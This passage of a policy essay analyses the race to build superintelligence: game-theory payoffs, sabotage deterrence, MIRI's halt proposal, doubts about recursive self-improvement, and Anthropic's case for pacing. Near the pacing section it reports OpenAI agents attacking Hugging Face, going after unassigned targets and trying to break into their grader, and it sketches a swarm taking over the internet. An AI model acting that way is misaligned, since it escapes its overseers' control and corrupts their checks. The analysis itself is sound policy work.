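Without that confidence, restraint fails. A lab that thinks its rival is equally likely to race or hold back can expect a payoff of 2 from holding back and 2.25 from racing, so it races. If the rival reasons the same way, both end up with 2. Each could have had 3 if both had held back, and neither would have gained by racing while the other held back. Lab A may race even if it knows that Lab B is afraid of the technology, because it suspects that Lab B doesn't trust it to hold back.

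Changing only one payoff understates the case for restraint, because a loss of control would also harm the lab that held back. If the same 37.5% risk applies whenever anyone races, the payoff for restraint against a racing rival falls from 1 to about 0.6, and the payoff for mutual racing falls from 2 to 1.25. A lab should then hold back if it thinks its rival is at least 56% likely to do the same, down from two-thirds.

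Experts disagree about which game fits reality. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon for the research organisation RAND, combines both games in one model. In it, countries' choices depend on what they earn from AI on the way to AGI and on how near and how costly they think AGI is. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, by Root (2026), also of RAND, concludes that existential risks could create conditions for cooperation in the race.

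In an assurance game, a false belief that the other side is racing can start a race. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, doubt that China is racing towards superintelligence. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and note that the United States has loosened its limits on selling advanced chips to China. American talk of a race could still lead China to start racing.

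### The Manhattan Trap

In 2024 a US congressional commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) challenged the reasoning behind such proposals. They accepted, for the sake of argument, two beliefs that Aschenbrenner and others rely on: that the first country with superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and put their own survival first. They argued that if both are true, racing is extremely dangerous for the country that does it.

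A superintelligence that could disable a country's nuclear deterrent would threaten that country's survival, so its government would have good reason to attack the project before it succeeded. The country running the project could avoid an attack only if its rival didn't understand the stakes, didn't know about the project, or expected to win the race itself. A rival that didn't understand the stakes wouldn't be racing, so there would be no reason to race against it. Keeping the project secret would be difficult because huge data centres are hard to hide. And a rival that expected to win would have to be close behind, which would leave the leader no time to spare for safety. A rival could also keep up by stealing the research, and if its spying failed, it would have more reason to attack.

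If the country finishes anyway, its system will be able to defeat every army in the world, including the country's own. The system will probably also have become that powerful very quickly, since slow progress would have given others time to catch up. Katzke and Futerman point out that AI research done by AI could cause such a leap, and that methods of control are most likely to fail during one. Even a system that obeys would give the few people in charge of it overwhelming power over everyone else in the country. They might use that power to stage a coup, even in a country that raced in order to protect democracy.

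They conclude that governments face an assurance game, which they call a trust dilemma. In their example, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and its rival gets 0. (Their table swaps these last two values, which doesn't fit the game they describe.) Racing is so much worse than mutual restraint that very little trust is needed. With these payoffs, a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than an 11% chance that its rival will too.

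People disagree about whether racing really is that much worse. In another of their examples, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't. If the United States regards the two outcomes as equally disastrous, it builds. Katzke and Futerman would reply, correctly, that an agreement could lower the 20%, but a government that put the risk of losing control at 1% would see little need for an agreement.

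Estimates from people who take the danger seriously may also be too low to make a lab prefer restraint. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, gave a 20% chance of catastrophe in 2023, and Amodei has put the chance of something going badly wrong for civilisation at 10–25%. In the two-lab game, a lab prefers mutual restraint to racing alone only if it thinks the risk is above 25%. That threshold assumes that losing control has a payoff of 0, only slightly worse than being left behind. If the payoff is −10, the threshold falls to about 7%. Two governments could therefore agree on the odds and still disagree about whether to race, because one of them thinks defeat by the other is nearly as bad as extinction.

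*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) calculates how bad a loss of control must look for rival countries to pause. It extends the 2013 model by letting each of two countries either race, with a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins, or pause, which is slower but safe. For two evenly matched countries in a winner-takes-all race, with the uncertainty about the outcome set low, a joint pause becomes stable once each thinks a catastrophe would be at least 1.6 times as bad as victory would be good. Between 1.6 and about 8.9 times, they are in an assurance game, in which each prefers to pause only if the other does. Above that range, each would pause whatever the other did.

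What governments believe therefore matters more than the true risk. Roussel and colleagues think concern is growing, but most of their evidence about governments dates from 2023 and 2024, when countries signed declarations and set up safety institutes. Washington's response to the labs in September 2026 suggests the opposite. When many developers each estimate the risk, the most optimistic developer decides what happens to everybody. Rendall and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. It can produce a catastrophe even if every developer is trying to be responsible, because the one that goes ahead has probably underestimated the danger most.

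### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes relying on a threat, which can restrain even a government that isn't worried about losing control of AI. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang now leads Meta's work on AI. They worry most about fully automated AI research. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that does research, each working 100 times as fast as a person. Even if this made overall progress only ten times faster, a decade of AI development would fit into a year. They think anyone who started such a process at full speed would probably lose control of it.

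They compare this with the first atomic test, which some scientists feared might ignite the atmosphere. The physicist Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable risk at three in a million. They expect that officials in an AI race might accept a risk above 10% to avoid falling behind. They have no faith in a voluntary halt, because armies want the abilities that would trigger it.

"Superintelligence Strategy" expects rivals to sabotage any project that threatens to dominate them or to escape control. It calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. A government would begin with spying and could move on to secret sabotage, such as corrupting a training run so that the finished model performs poorly. It could then escalate to open cyberattacks on power or cooling systems, then to missile strikes on data centres, and finally to a wider conflict. Defence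 would be difficult, because burying a data centre would make it take three to five times as long to build and could bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and it would still be open to hackers and disloyal staff.

In the two-lab game, sabotage has the same effect as the danger of losing control. If a sabotaged project is worth nothing, a chance of sabotage above 25% makes racing alone worse than mutual restraint, even for a government certain that it can control what it builds. This makes the proposal useful when governments disagree about the risk of losing control. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) also treats sabotage as a possible default and suggests that the threat alone might lead countries to police themselves.

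Katzke and Futerman list the prospect of attack among the dangers of racing, while Hendrycks and his co-authors rely on it to keep the peace. It can do so only if each side knows what will provoke the other, and AI research has no obvious red line. Unlike a missile launch, which is unmistakable, the automation of research advances a few percentage points at a time, on chips that might have been used to answer customers' questions the day before. A government that attacks when AI does half of a lab's research may wreck an ordinary business, but if it waits until AI does all of the research, it may be too late. Hendrycks and his co-authors themselves call setting these thresholds a "wicked" problem, meaning one with no clean technical solution.

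Even a clear line would be hard to monitor. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that countries would find it harder to see each other's progress than the plan's supporters admit. Automated research makes this worse, because a lab could speed up a great deal in its existing buildings. Hendrycks and his co-authors hope that the threat of sabotage will persuade countries to accept inspections, perhaps by AI systems that report only whether a site is following the rules. That might work, but the inspectors would still need to know which projects break the rules.

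Rendall and colleagues also doubt that governments would carry out the threat. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks may not do enough damage, and both leading countries have nuclear weapons. They think an attack is more likely if a rival's AI is visibly and rapidly improving itself, but by then the attacker would have little time left and the rival would have the most to defend.

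Other critics object to the threat of sabotage itself, which Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND called "unilateral and coercive". AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* replies that sabotage would be self-defence against a country seeking to dominate everyone else. The country under attack would be unlikely to see it that way. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr would rather have countries restrain themselves, reassure each other and become harder to harm.

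### Stopping altogether

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, want to end the race before anyone has to rely on such threats. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction is unacceptable. They point out that the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people. They don't think anyone knows how to make a superintelligence safe, and they want governments to be ready for a halt that lasts decades.

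One country could not do this alone. They estimate that if the United States stopped, a Chinese company might catch up in about six months, and that if China stopped too, someone else would probably catch up within a couple of years. The two countries would therefore lead a coalition and press every other country to join.

The agreement would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, and runs above 10²² would need approval and monitoring. The ban would have covered DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025 that took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. People could still use existing models, but nobody could keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

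Limits on training would soon stop working if research continued. Scher and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency has historically tripled each year. After five years at that rate, a legal training run could produce a model that would have taken 243 times as much compute at the start. The agreement would therefore also ban research that brings superintelligence closer, though they admit that banning research is normally a bad idea.

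They want the halt to begin before AI can do much of its own research. After that, a country could make progress just by running models it already had, so inspectors would have to police how people used AI as well as how they trained it. The models might also find efficiency gains large enough to make up for a shortage of chips. If METR is right about how much AI already contributes to Anthropic's progress, there may not be much time left to begin the halt before that point.

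Even if governments agreed to stop, a country that secretly kept going would have few competitors left, and the country that was behind when everyone stopped would be the most tempted. Roussel and colleagues' model shows how strong the temptation could be. In one case, the leader has an 88% chance of winning if both countries behave the same way. If the leader pauses and the follower secretly races, the follower's chance rises from 12% to 38%. The follower will keep its promise only if it thinks a catastrophe would be at least 3.6 times as bad as victory would be good. The leader would pause even against a racing rival if it put that ratio above about 1.4. Between 1.4 and 3.6, the more cautious the leader is, the better the follower's chances.

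Katzke and Futerman argue that a rational government would have no reason to cheat on a halt, since it would share in any disaster. That is a good reply if the government agrees about the danger. But a government that thinks it can control a superintelligence would see only the advantage of building one first, and a halt would leave that opportunity open for years.

The agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues at MIRI relies on inspections to catch cheats, followed by sanctions and, if necessary, disruption of the offending project, so it also rests on a threat of force. Because the agreement lets existing chips keep running, a country that openly broke it might build a superintelligence before anyone could respond. Scrapping the chips and the factories that make them might lengthen the time needed to a decade or more, but people would lose much of the AI they already use. Scher and colleagues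 concede that leaders who feared a secret project might one day consider abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

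## The case that self-improvement is too weak to drive a race

Sceptics doubt that AI will soon make AI research far more productive, which the cases for and against racing both assume. Hardly any of them deny that AI already helps, and several expect fast progress for years. But they think diminishing returns absorb most of each gain before it can contribute to the next, because easy ideas run out, experiments take time and chips, and good research is hard to recognise. If they are right, a lab that moves its compute into research gets a somewhat better model but not a decisive lead.

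### How far the loop falls short

Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimated from the best current data that the feedback from better AI to better AI research would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. Naam, a futurist who predicted cheap solar power early, expects AI to keep improving faster than nearly any other technology and rejects only the idea of runaway self-improvement.

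Yudkowsky compares self-improvement to a nuclear pile, which needs a *k* of at least 1 to keep going. Naam's estimate, read loosely, puts *k* between 0.1 and 0.2. At 0.2, a gain of 100 from outside the loop, such as from new chips or a human researcher's idea, leads to another 20, then 4, then less than 1, for a total of 125. Before it dies out, the loop adds a quarter to what people and chips would have achieved anyway.

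In a follow-up essay, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam (2026) cited OpenAI's own figures on its use of AI per researcher, measured in tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write. That use rose 124-fold, while the number of experiments per researcher rose only 1.6-fold over the same period. If the extra AI caused all of the extra experiments, each doubling of AI use increased the number of experiments per researcher by about 7%.

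That is a very poor return, but the number of experiments is a crude measure of progress. Agents might help a researcher choose better experiments without running many more. A shortage of chips for experiments could also explain the figures, in which case they would be weak evidence about the quality of the AI's work.

Naam also cites a report from Anthropic that more powerful AI has been key to *maintaining* its pace of progress. If so, a lab needs ever better researchers just to keep the same pace. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, reports that the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas reached a similar view from spending data. They found that each unit of AI progress costs more than the last, probably because ideas are getting harder to find. But they also found that progress has sped up, while Naam saw no sign of this. Progress can speed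 up despite rising costs if spending grows faster than costs do. The dispute is over how much of the speed-up comes from AI itself, and METR's guess for Anthropic, about 80%, is hard to reconcile with a *k* of 0.2.

### More agents on the same problem

An intelligence explosion needs a closed loop of self-improvement that amplifies itself and keeps running without losing efficiency. In *Lossy self-improvement*, a 2026 essay in the newsletter Interconnects, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert expects models to become central to building models, but with more waste and repetition as labs add agents and compute. He therefore thinks progress will look more linear than exponential.

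Limited supervision is one source of waste. A researcher who directs three or four agents gets much more done than one who works alone. Some people can use 30 or 40, but hardly anyone could think of 300 or 400 worthwhile tasks a day, and Lambert expects AI supervisors to reach the same limit soon. Copies of one model also tend to come up with the same ideas.

In a second essay, Naam makes the related argument that running more agents in parallel lets a lab solve many problems sooner, but does much less to help it solve harder ones. If one attempt at a problem has a 1% chance of success, 100 independent attempts have a 63% chance and 500 have more than 99%, so another 10,000 add almost nothing. If the chance is one in a billion, even 10,000 attempts have only a one in 100,000 chance. The odds are even lower if the agents all make the same mistakes.

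Since Lambert wrote, though, a swarm of some 10,000 OpenAI agents has solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. He had thought it "nearly impossible" to channel that many agents at one problem. The result weakens his argument about mathematics more than his argument about AI research, because checking a proof takes little work once an agent has found it. A lab with 10,000 ideas for training a model has to test them to find the best one.

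### Not enough chips to test the ideas

Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, has remarked that automated research depends on growth in compute. This matters for the race because a lab can raise its research share only so far. A lab that devotes 25% of its compute to research can double its research compute by going to 50%, and double it again by going to 100%, which means dropping every customer. To keep speeding up after that, it needs more chips, which depend on factories, power stations and money. Much of that money would have come from the customers it dropped.

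Dean Ball adds in his Hyperdimensional essay that scarce compute creates work AI can't easily take over. When a lab can't test everything, people have to decide whose idea gets the chips, which involves office politics as well as science. Lambert agrees that leaders won't hand billions of dollars' worth of compute to AI systems to use as they like, although he thinks this will slow progress only a little. Some research also needs data from the physical world. Ball's example is a robot that can do any manual job, which may need recordings of human movement that no AI researcher can produce in a data centre.

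Ball isn't a sceptic himself, and he points out that the labs have much larger data centres on the way. A chip shortage might slow the loop in one year and ease in the next. Estimates of how tightly chips limit research vary widely.

### Knowing which research is good

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between tasks whose results a computer can check and open-ended ones. Most tests of AI's research ability use checkable tasks, on which models have improved quickly. For their project CRUX, they asked leading agents to do open-ended AI research and write papers about it. Expert reviewers rejected the papers outright. The researchers plan to repeat the test with better models.

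A lab needs faster training more than it needs publications, so a rejected paper isn't quite the right test of its research. Much AI research consists of small efficiency gains that no journal would publish. But Lambert sees the same problem in this work. Agents can reliably lower a model's loss, the error it makes when predicting text, yet people don't always find the resulting model more useful. In the later stages of training, he says, more than 90% of the difficulty lies in the last 1–3% of performance, especially in getting it without damaging the model's other skills. During his doctorate he heard similar promises about AutoML, software that searched automatically for better model designs, but it never changed his job.

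In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) replies that AI research has plenty of checkable goals, such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen or how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game. He also describes a study in which he and a Princeton student compared public training datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the improvement than better designs did, and the better data came mostly from filtering text more carefully or generating it artificially. AI researchers can do both without expertise in other fields, so Patel expects AI will be able to as well.

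One of his critics, Cindy Wu, objected that defining a measure nobody can game is most of the work. Patel's examples answer this well for the first stage of training, where prediction error has been a good guide for years, but less well for the stages Lambert describes, where a lab has to balance many goals. AI might therefore speed up the first stage enormously and leave people as the bottleneck in the later ones.

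Narayanan, writing on his own in September 2026, expected this to happen even if AI did every task that anyone could specify. People would keep the work between the tasks, which is essential but hard to write down. He pointed to software, where many teams now let AI write almost all their code. They release updates somewhat faster, but it isn't clear that users are better off.

### What the sceptics disagree about

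In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, Williams (2026) separates claims about where AI is heading from claims about how fast and how far it will go. The sceptics in this section mostly accept the direction but disagree with each other about the speed and what limits it.

Lambert's argument depends on people staying involved in the research, since he thinks models won't replace top researchers any time soon. Naam, however, argues that returns would diminish even if AI did all the research and coding. An agent with excellent research judgement would therefore be a serious problem for Lambert's argument, but Naam could accept it without changing his conclusion. Better data on the strength of the self-improvement loop could change Naam's mind, and he says such data is badly needed. He adds that forecasters have often underestimated AI and that he "could well be next".

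Much of Kapoor and colleagues' case would hold even if they were wrong on both of those points. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, and they want to measure recursive self-improvement because they take it seriously. Their main claim is that a model takes time to affect the world after it leaves the lab. For example, a new drug still needs clinical trials, and companies and governments take years to reorganise. A lab with a far better model might therefore struggle to turn it into power over anyone. They don't treat these delays as fixed, however, and hope to shorten some of them.

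### An ordinary rivalry

Weak feedback would make competition between AI labs look much like competition between drug companies or chip designers. These firms spend heavily on research and watch each other closely. One pulls ahead with a good product, and then another does, but nobody expects the first to stay ahead forever.

A weak loop changes little under the formula for a lab's best research share. Without feedback, the value of research (*R*) was 100 and the best share was 25%. With *k* between 0.1 and 0.2, *R* rises to 111–125 and the best share to 31–39%. A lab that stayed at 25% would lose at most about 1% of its total value. The loss was 4% when each round passed on a third of its gain.

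Rivalry adds to that loss, but less than before. Suppose that weak feedback shrinks every gap in the original two-lab game to a tenth of its size. The payoffs are then 3.1 for racing alone, 3 for mutual restraint, 2.9 for mutual racing and 2.8 for restraint against a racing rival. The game is still a prisoner's dilemma, but each lab gains only 0.1 by racing. A small fine would be enough to make a lab choose restraint, and its own unease about the risks might be too.

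A lab could also survive a pause more easily. When progress doesn't accelerate, a lab that stops for three months is still three months behind a year later, and it can try to catch up by hiring people or copying what works. During the pause it could rent its research chips to customers. It would probably lose some business to rivals with better models, perhaps a lot if customers switch easily, but it would remain a competitor.

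### When a small advantage is enough

Self-improvement that is too weak to sustain itself can still change which of two nearly level labs is ahead. With *k* between 0.1 and 0.2, a lab that uses AI in its research makes 11% to 25% more progress with the same people and chips. After a year, it is six weeks to three months ahead of an otherwise identical lab that does not.

How much it matters which lab comes first depends on what that lab gains. If the first to reach some level of capability gains a decisive military advantage, as Aschenbrenner expects, a six-week lead could justify almost any spending, whether it came from an intelligence explosion or ordinary hard work. If the first lab gains only a good quarter's sales, the labs are in an ordinary rivalry. The sceptics therefore also need to show that a lead of a few weeks brings no permanent advantage. Naam's estimate alone doesn't establish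 this, though Kapoor and colleagues argue for something like it.

Williams' distinction also applies here. A government may be quite wrong about the speed of AI progress but right that its rival is getting stronger. It would then have reason to compete, though not in a panic.

### Racing on a belief

The sceptics also have to convince the people who run the labs, and so far they haven't. Clark, the Anthropic co-founder, spoke to economists and bankers at an International Monetary Fund meeting in October 2026. Introducing the speech in *Import AI 477*, Clark (2026) called it evident that "we're in the early stages of the singularity". Stan (2026) reported in *"The window for action may close"* that weeks before the speech, scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic had joined Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of modern AI, in warning that automated research could set off an intelligence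 explosion.

These beliefs affect what labs build. In a social media post that Smith quotes in introducing Naam's first essay, Noam Brown of OpenAI said that getting models to do AI research was the company's top priority by a wide margin, ahead of making models that sell. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) doubts that automating AI research would be enough to produce superintelligence in every field, but observes that labs have made this expectation their strategy and have narrowed their aim from general intelligence to coding and AI research. OpenAI says nobody should pursue *fully* autonomous self-improvement until it is safe, which still leaves labs a great deal of room to compete short of that.

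A company that doubts an explosion will happen may still race. Suppose its board thinks that racing for no reason would waste 5% of the company's value, while holding back during a real explosion would cost it half. The board should then race if it puts the chance of an explosion above one in eleven, so it would race even if it were 90% sure Naam is right. Its rivals, who can see its spending but not its doubts, would take this as a sign that it expects an explosion.

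The race can then seem to confirm the belief in self-improvement behind it. If every lab moves chips into research, models improve faster because more compute is going into them, and to outsiders this looks much like AI improving itself. Satellite photographs of Soviet launch sites eased American fears of a missile gap, but photographs can't show how much of a lab's progress comes from its AI.

If the returns really are weak, a lab that neglects its customers for research will have less money and little to show for it, which might eventually discourage labs from racing. But Narayanan argues that researchers can see at once that they are producing more, while real scientific progress becomes clear only in retrospect. A lab could mistake higher output for progress for years, and its rivals would have to decide each quarter whether to match its investment in research.

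## The case for slowing down without stopping

Pacing is a middle course between racing and stopping, in which the industry would go faster when security and institutions were keeping up and slower when they weren't. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, contrasts it with a pause, which stops progress and then restarts it, perhaps from a worse position. Leicht favours pacing but complains that nobody knows what it would mean in practice.

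Anthropic has argued for pacing at greater length than any other lab. It also competes for the customers and investors that a slower race would affect, so its reasons need the same scrutiny as those of OpenAI or SpaceX.

### How Anthropic changed its position

In January 2026, Amodei still thought slowing down was essentially impossible because autocracies would carry on if democracies held back (Puel, 2026, *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA (texte intégral)*).

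By June Anthropic was less definite, and in *When AI builds itself* it described three possible futures. Progress might stall while today's models spread through the economy. AI might do most of the development while people still chose the directions and judged the results, which Anthropic thought most likely. Or AI might build its own successors, at a pace set by compute and efficiency gains. Anthropic was least sure what would then happen to alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what their developers intend. Faults that are rare in today's models could become more common and harder to understand as each model built the next.

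Anthropic concluded that the world should have the option of slowing down, and expected to slow or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. It acknowledged that much of what a pause requires was missing. A pause needs agreement on what triggers it, what ends it and who settles disputes, and a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo. Earlier arms control systems took decades to build, and Anthropic wrote that "we don't have that long."

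The July petition by lab employees, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), gave the idea its name. Pachocki of OpenAI and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, were among those who signed it. So was John Schulman of the AI company Thinking Machines, who wanted labs to start designing ways to slow down before the government got involved.

Amodei had wanted the option to slow down, but in September he began to favor actually doing so, for two reasons. The first was that progress had accelerated since the summer, and he thought it could outpace people's ability to understand and control AI. The second was the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which went after targets nobody had assigned them, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to break into the system that was grading them. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with similar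 faults could take over the entire internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He acknowledged less severe incidents at Anthropic and asked every frontier lab to act as if the attack had been its own.

Someone who agrees with Naam that self-improvement is weak could still accept the second reason, because a swarm could be dangerous even if it didn't come from an intelligence explosion. With slower progress, the swarm would arrive later.

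### What the extra time is for

In 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Amodei thinks this "made little sense", because nobody could have used the time well. The models of 2023 couldn't act coherently as agents or deceive anyone in a significant way. Studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models misbehave in ways that researchers can examine, and he thinks an extra year or two of studying this behavior, before models reach critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the risk. The public would also have more time to decide how it wants people to use AI.

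He is probably right about the laboratory work, but governments could have used 2023 to learn how to inspect data centres and to write rules for a slowdown. Neither task required a model that could misbehave, and the lack of such inspections and rules is now one of Anthropic's main reasons for not pausing alone. The same argument would also justify putting off a slowdown every year, since next year's models will always teach researchers more than this year's.

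Gaining a year or two would take a large cut in speed. If critical capabilities are twelve months away at the current pace, labs would have to halve the pace to gain twelve months and cut it to a third to gain twenty-four. Halving it may be less drastic than it sounds. If METR is right that progress at Anthropic has doubled in speed since October 2025, halving it would only return Anthropic to its pace at that time, which few people then thought slow.

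### Why Amodei would not stop altogether

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that developers can make AI safe. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be made safe. He also has a personal reason to care about the benefits, because his father died of a disease that doctors could cure a few years later.

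This case rests on Amodei's view that the risk from AI development depends on how carefully people train a model, how well they can see what it is doing, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He rejects the comparison to a roll of dice with fixed odds, and thinks the right choices can make the risks "very small". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei asserts this instead of arguing for it, and adds that Amodei has to take this position because nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy.

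Only the concern about authoritarian states clearly favours pacing over a pause of a year or two. Both would delay the most advanced medical benefits by about the same amount and leave time to make AI safe. The case for pacing over a pause therefore depends largely on how bad it would be for China to lead. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States can't just stop while China continues, but finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". Amodei would need to say which capabilities matter, how far ahead China would have to be and for how long. Bauschard also asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control AI if it became powerful enough to outweigh factories, energy and alliances.

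### Three steps on different clocks

In the first of Amodei's three steps, the evaluators would check training methods as well as finished models, report incidents and confirm that the lab was keeping its safety commitments. He considers this evaluation the key to verifying any later promise about pace. The second step, shared standards and speed limits for companies in democracies, needs government help partly because competition law restricts what rivals can agree to. The third, coordination with authoritarian governments, depends on how well anyone can verify that they are complying. He says the steps needn't come strictly in order.

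By November there had been some progress on all three. Amodei reported that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, and that a White House accord on superintelligence had called for similar steps across the industry. The White House had also taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Amodei wanted more cooperation with China but also wanted to keep American export controls. He now also proposed a law that would include a speed limit on AI that builds AI.

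The weak point of Amodei's plan is its timetable. His warning about a swarm covers roughly March to September 2027, but two of his three steps depend on governments. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he had already compared political institutions to Treebeard, Tolkien's talking tree, who takes a day to say hello. In the months Amodei worries about most, people may have to rely largely on what labs do voluntarily.

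### The race to the top

Anthropic responds to the charge that it is fuelling a dangerous race by saying that it has also started a better one, which Amodei calls the "Race to the Top". He means showing that careful practices are compatible with commercial success, so that competitors come under pressure to copy them, not building safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI. Other labs can adopt safety methods that Anthropic publishes, and the public can oversee the industry better if it knows the risks.

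Amodei's most specific example is recruitment. Many people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he asks each to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that after a few such messages, those companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice. He sometimes sees similar effects with customers and the press.

This is plausible, and an easy way to influence a rival, but the evidence comes from the chief executive of the company doing the influencing. Mowshowitz likes the mechanism but sees how it could mislead a rival. A candidate who wants to fit in at Anthropic may cite whatever practice the company is known for, and the rival may then overestimate how much recruits care about it.

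Amodei concedes a "real tension". A leading company can do more to raise other companies' standards, but being ahead also speeds up the field. In a footnote, he adds that a company that is behind can still drive a race to the top, though less powerfully.

A made-up calculation shows why that footnote matters. Suppose the chance of catastrophe would be 20% without a careful lab. If the lab leads the field, it improves its rivals' habits, which lowers the risk by two percentage points. But it also brings dangerous AI forward by four months, and each lost month of preparation adds half a point, so the risk stays at 20%. If the lab is in second place, its example lowers the risk by only 1.5 points, but if it speeds up the field by just one month, the risk falls to 19%.

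Amodei compares a world with Anthropic to a world without it. A lab deciding how hard to race should also compare being first with being second. Mowshowitz makes this point by observing that a company can race to the top from second place. He thinks Anthropic's racing encourages others to race to superintelligence as well as to the top, which does more harm than good if the "top" is still far from safe.

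A lab in second place can still do harm, because a close rival gives the leader a reason to cut corners, as Armstrong and colleagues' model shows. In the made-up case, a second-placed lab that sped up the field by three months would do no good. Nobody has measured either effect in the real industry, so outsiders have little evidence for checking Amodei's claim that Anthropic's track record validates the strategy.

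### Who sets the pace?

Anthropic's main competitors welcomed the September essay. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and said OpenAI would also give evaluators employee-like access (Reece, 2026, *Pacing the frontier*). He expected the shift towards safety to have downsides, but thought it worthwhile to keep people confident that American companies were developing AI responsibly (Deccan Chronicle, 2026, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development*). Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, posted "Dario is right" and repeated his view that AGI is a greater risk to humanity than nuclear weapons (Gibson, 2026, *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*).

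Altman matched only the step that slows a lab down the least, and Musk made no commitments. Competitors also have selfish reasons to like the idea, since a lab that is behind gains if the leader slows down. Musk signed the 2023 letter in support of a pause and launched xAI the same year.

Dave Karpf, a critic of the technology industry, thinks the company winning a race shouldn't set its pace. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he grants that Amodei is sincere and right about commercial pressure. But he says Amodei's concern "clearly takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions", since Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay Anthropic's public listing in November. Karpf adds that Amodei's proposals all favour Anthropic, which already carries out the tests and audits it wants the government to require.

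Karpf is especially sceptical of the evaluators. Amodei compares them with the supervisors who work inside banks, but the government requires those supervisors to be there and backs them with the threat of heavy fines. Pay is also a problem, because an evaluator who earns a fifth of what the engineer at the next desk earns will eventually apply for a job at Anthropic, and one who earns as much will probably depend on funders who have a stake in the company. Karpf expects a relationship like the one between Enron and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, before the energy company collapsed in 2001.

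This is a strong objection to a voluntary scheme, since a company can withdraw access it gave freely, but it is weaker against the law Amodei proposed two months later. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) quotes passages in which he calls for the law to require evaluators at every frontier lab and let the government block both the release of a model and its training. He also opposes weakening companies' liability for harm. Someone who wanted the industry to police itself would not take these positions, but Karpf's worry about a company helping to write its own rules remains.

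Others see commercial advantage in the slowdown itself. Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, accepts that the call for a slowdown may be sincere but thinks the extra time would be strategically useful to the frontier labs. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. Whatever the motive, if the danger is real, a slowdown that also helps Anthropic is still worth having, provided that someone other than Anthropic checks the terms.

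### Critics who want more

The mathematician Olle Häggström objects that pacing slows AI development without stopping it. He compares the situation to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon without knowing where the edge is. After the September essay, he described Amodei's proposal as slowing to about 50 km/h. In November, Anthropic announced that it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones. Häggström (2026) then revised the figure to 85 km/h in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*.

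If the edge is twelve months away at 90 km/h, slowing to 50 gains almost ten months, close to the year Amodei hopes for, while slowing to 85 gains about three weeks. Häggström would object to 50 as well, because a driver who can't see the edge can't know that ten more months will be enough. Amodei would have to reply that the fog lifts as the car moves, since researchers learn something from each new model about how AI goes wrong.

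Häggström also objects that Amodei recommends waits of 60 to 90 days for everyone but won't adopt them without a guarantee that competitors will too. He argues that anyone on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay it, whatever others do. He supports the campaign for labs to stop unilaterally and raise awareness, which has divided people who agree about the danger.

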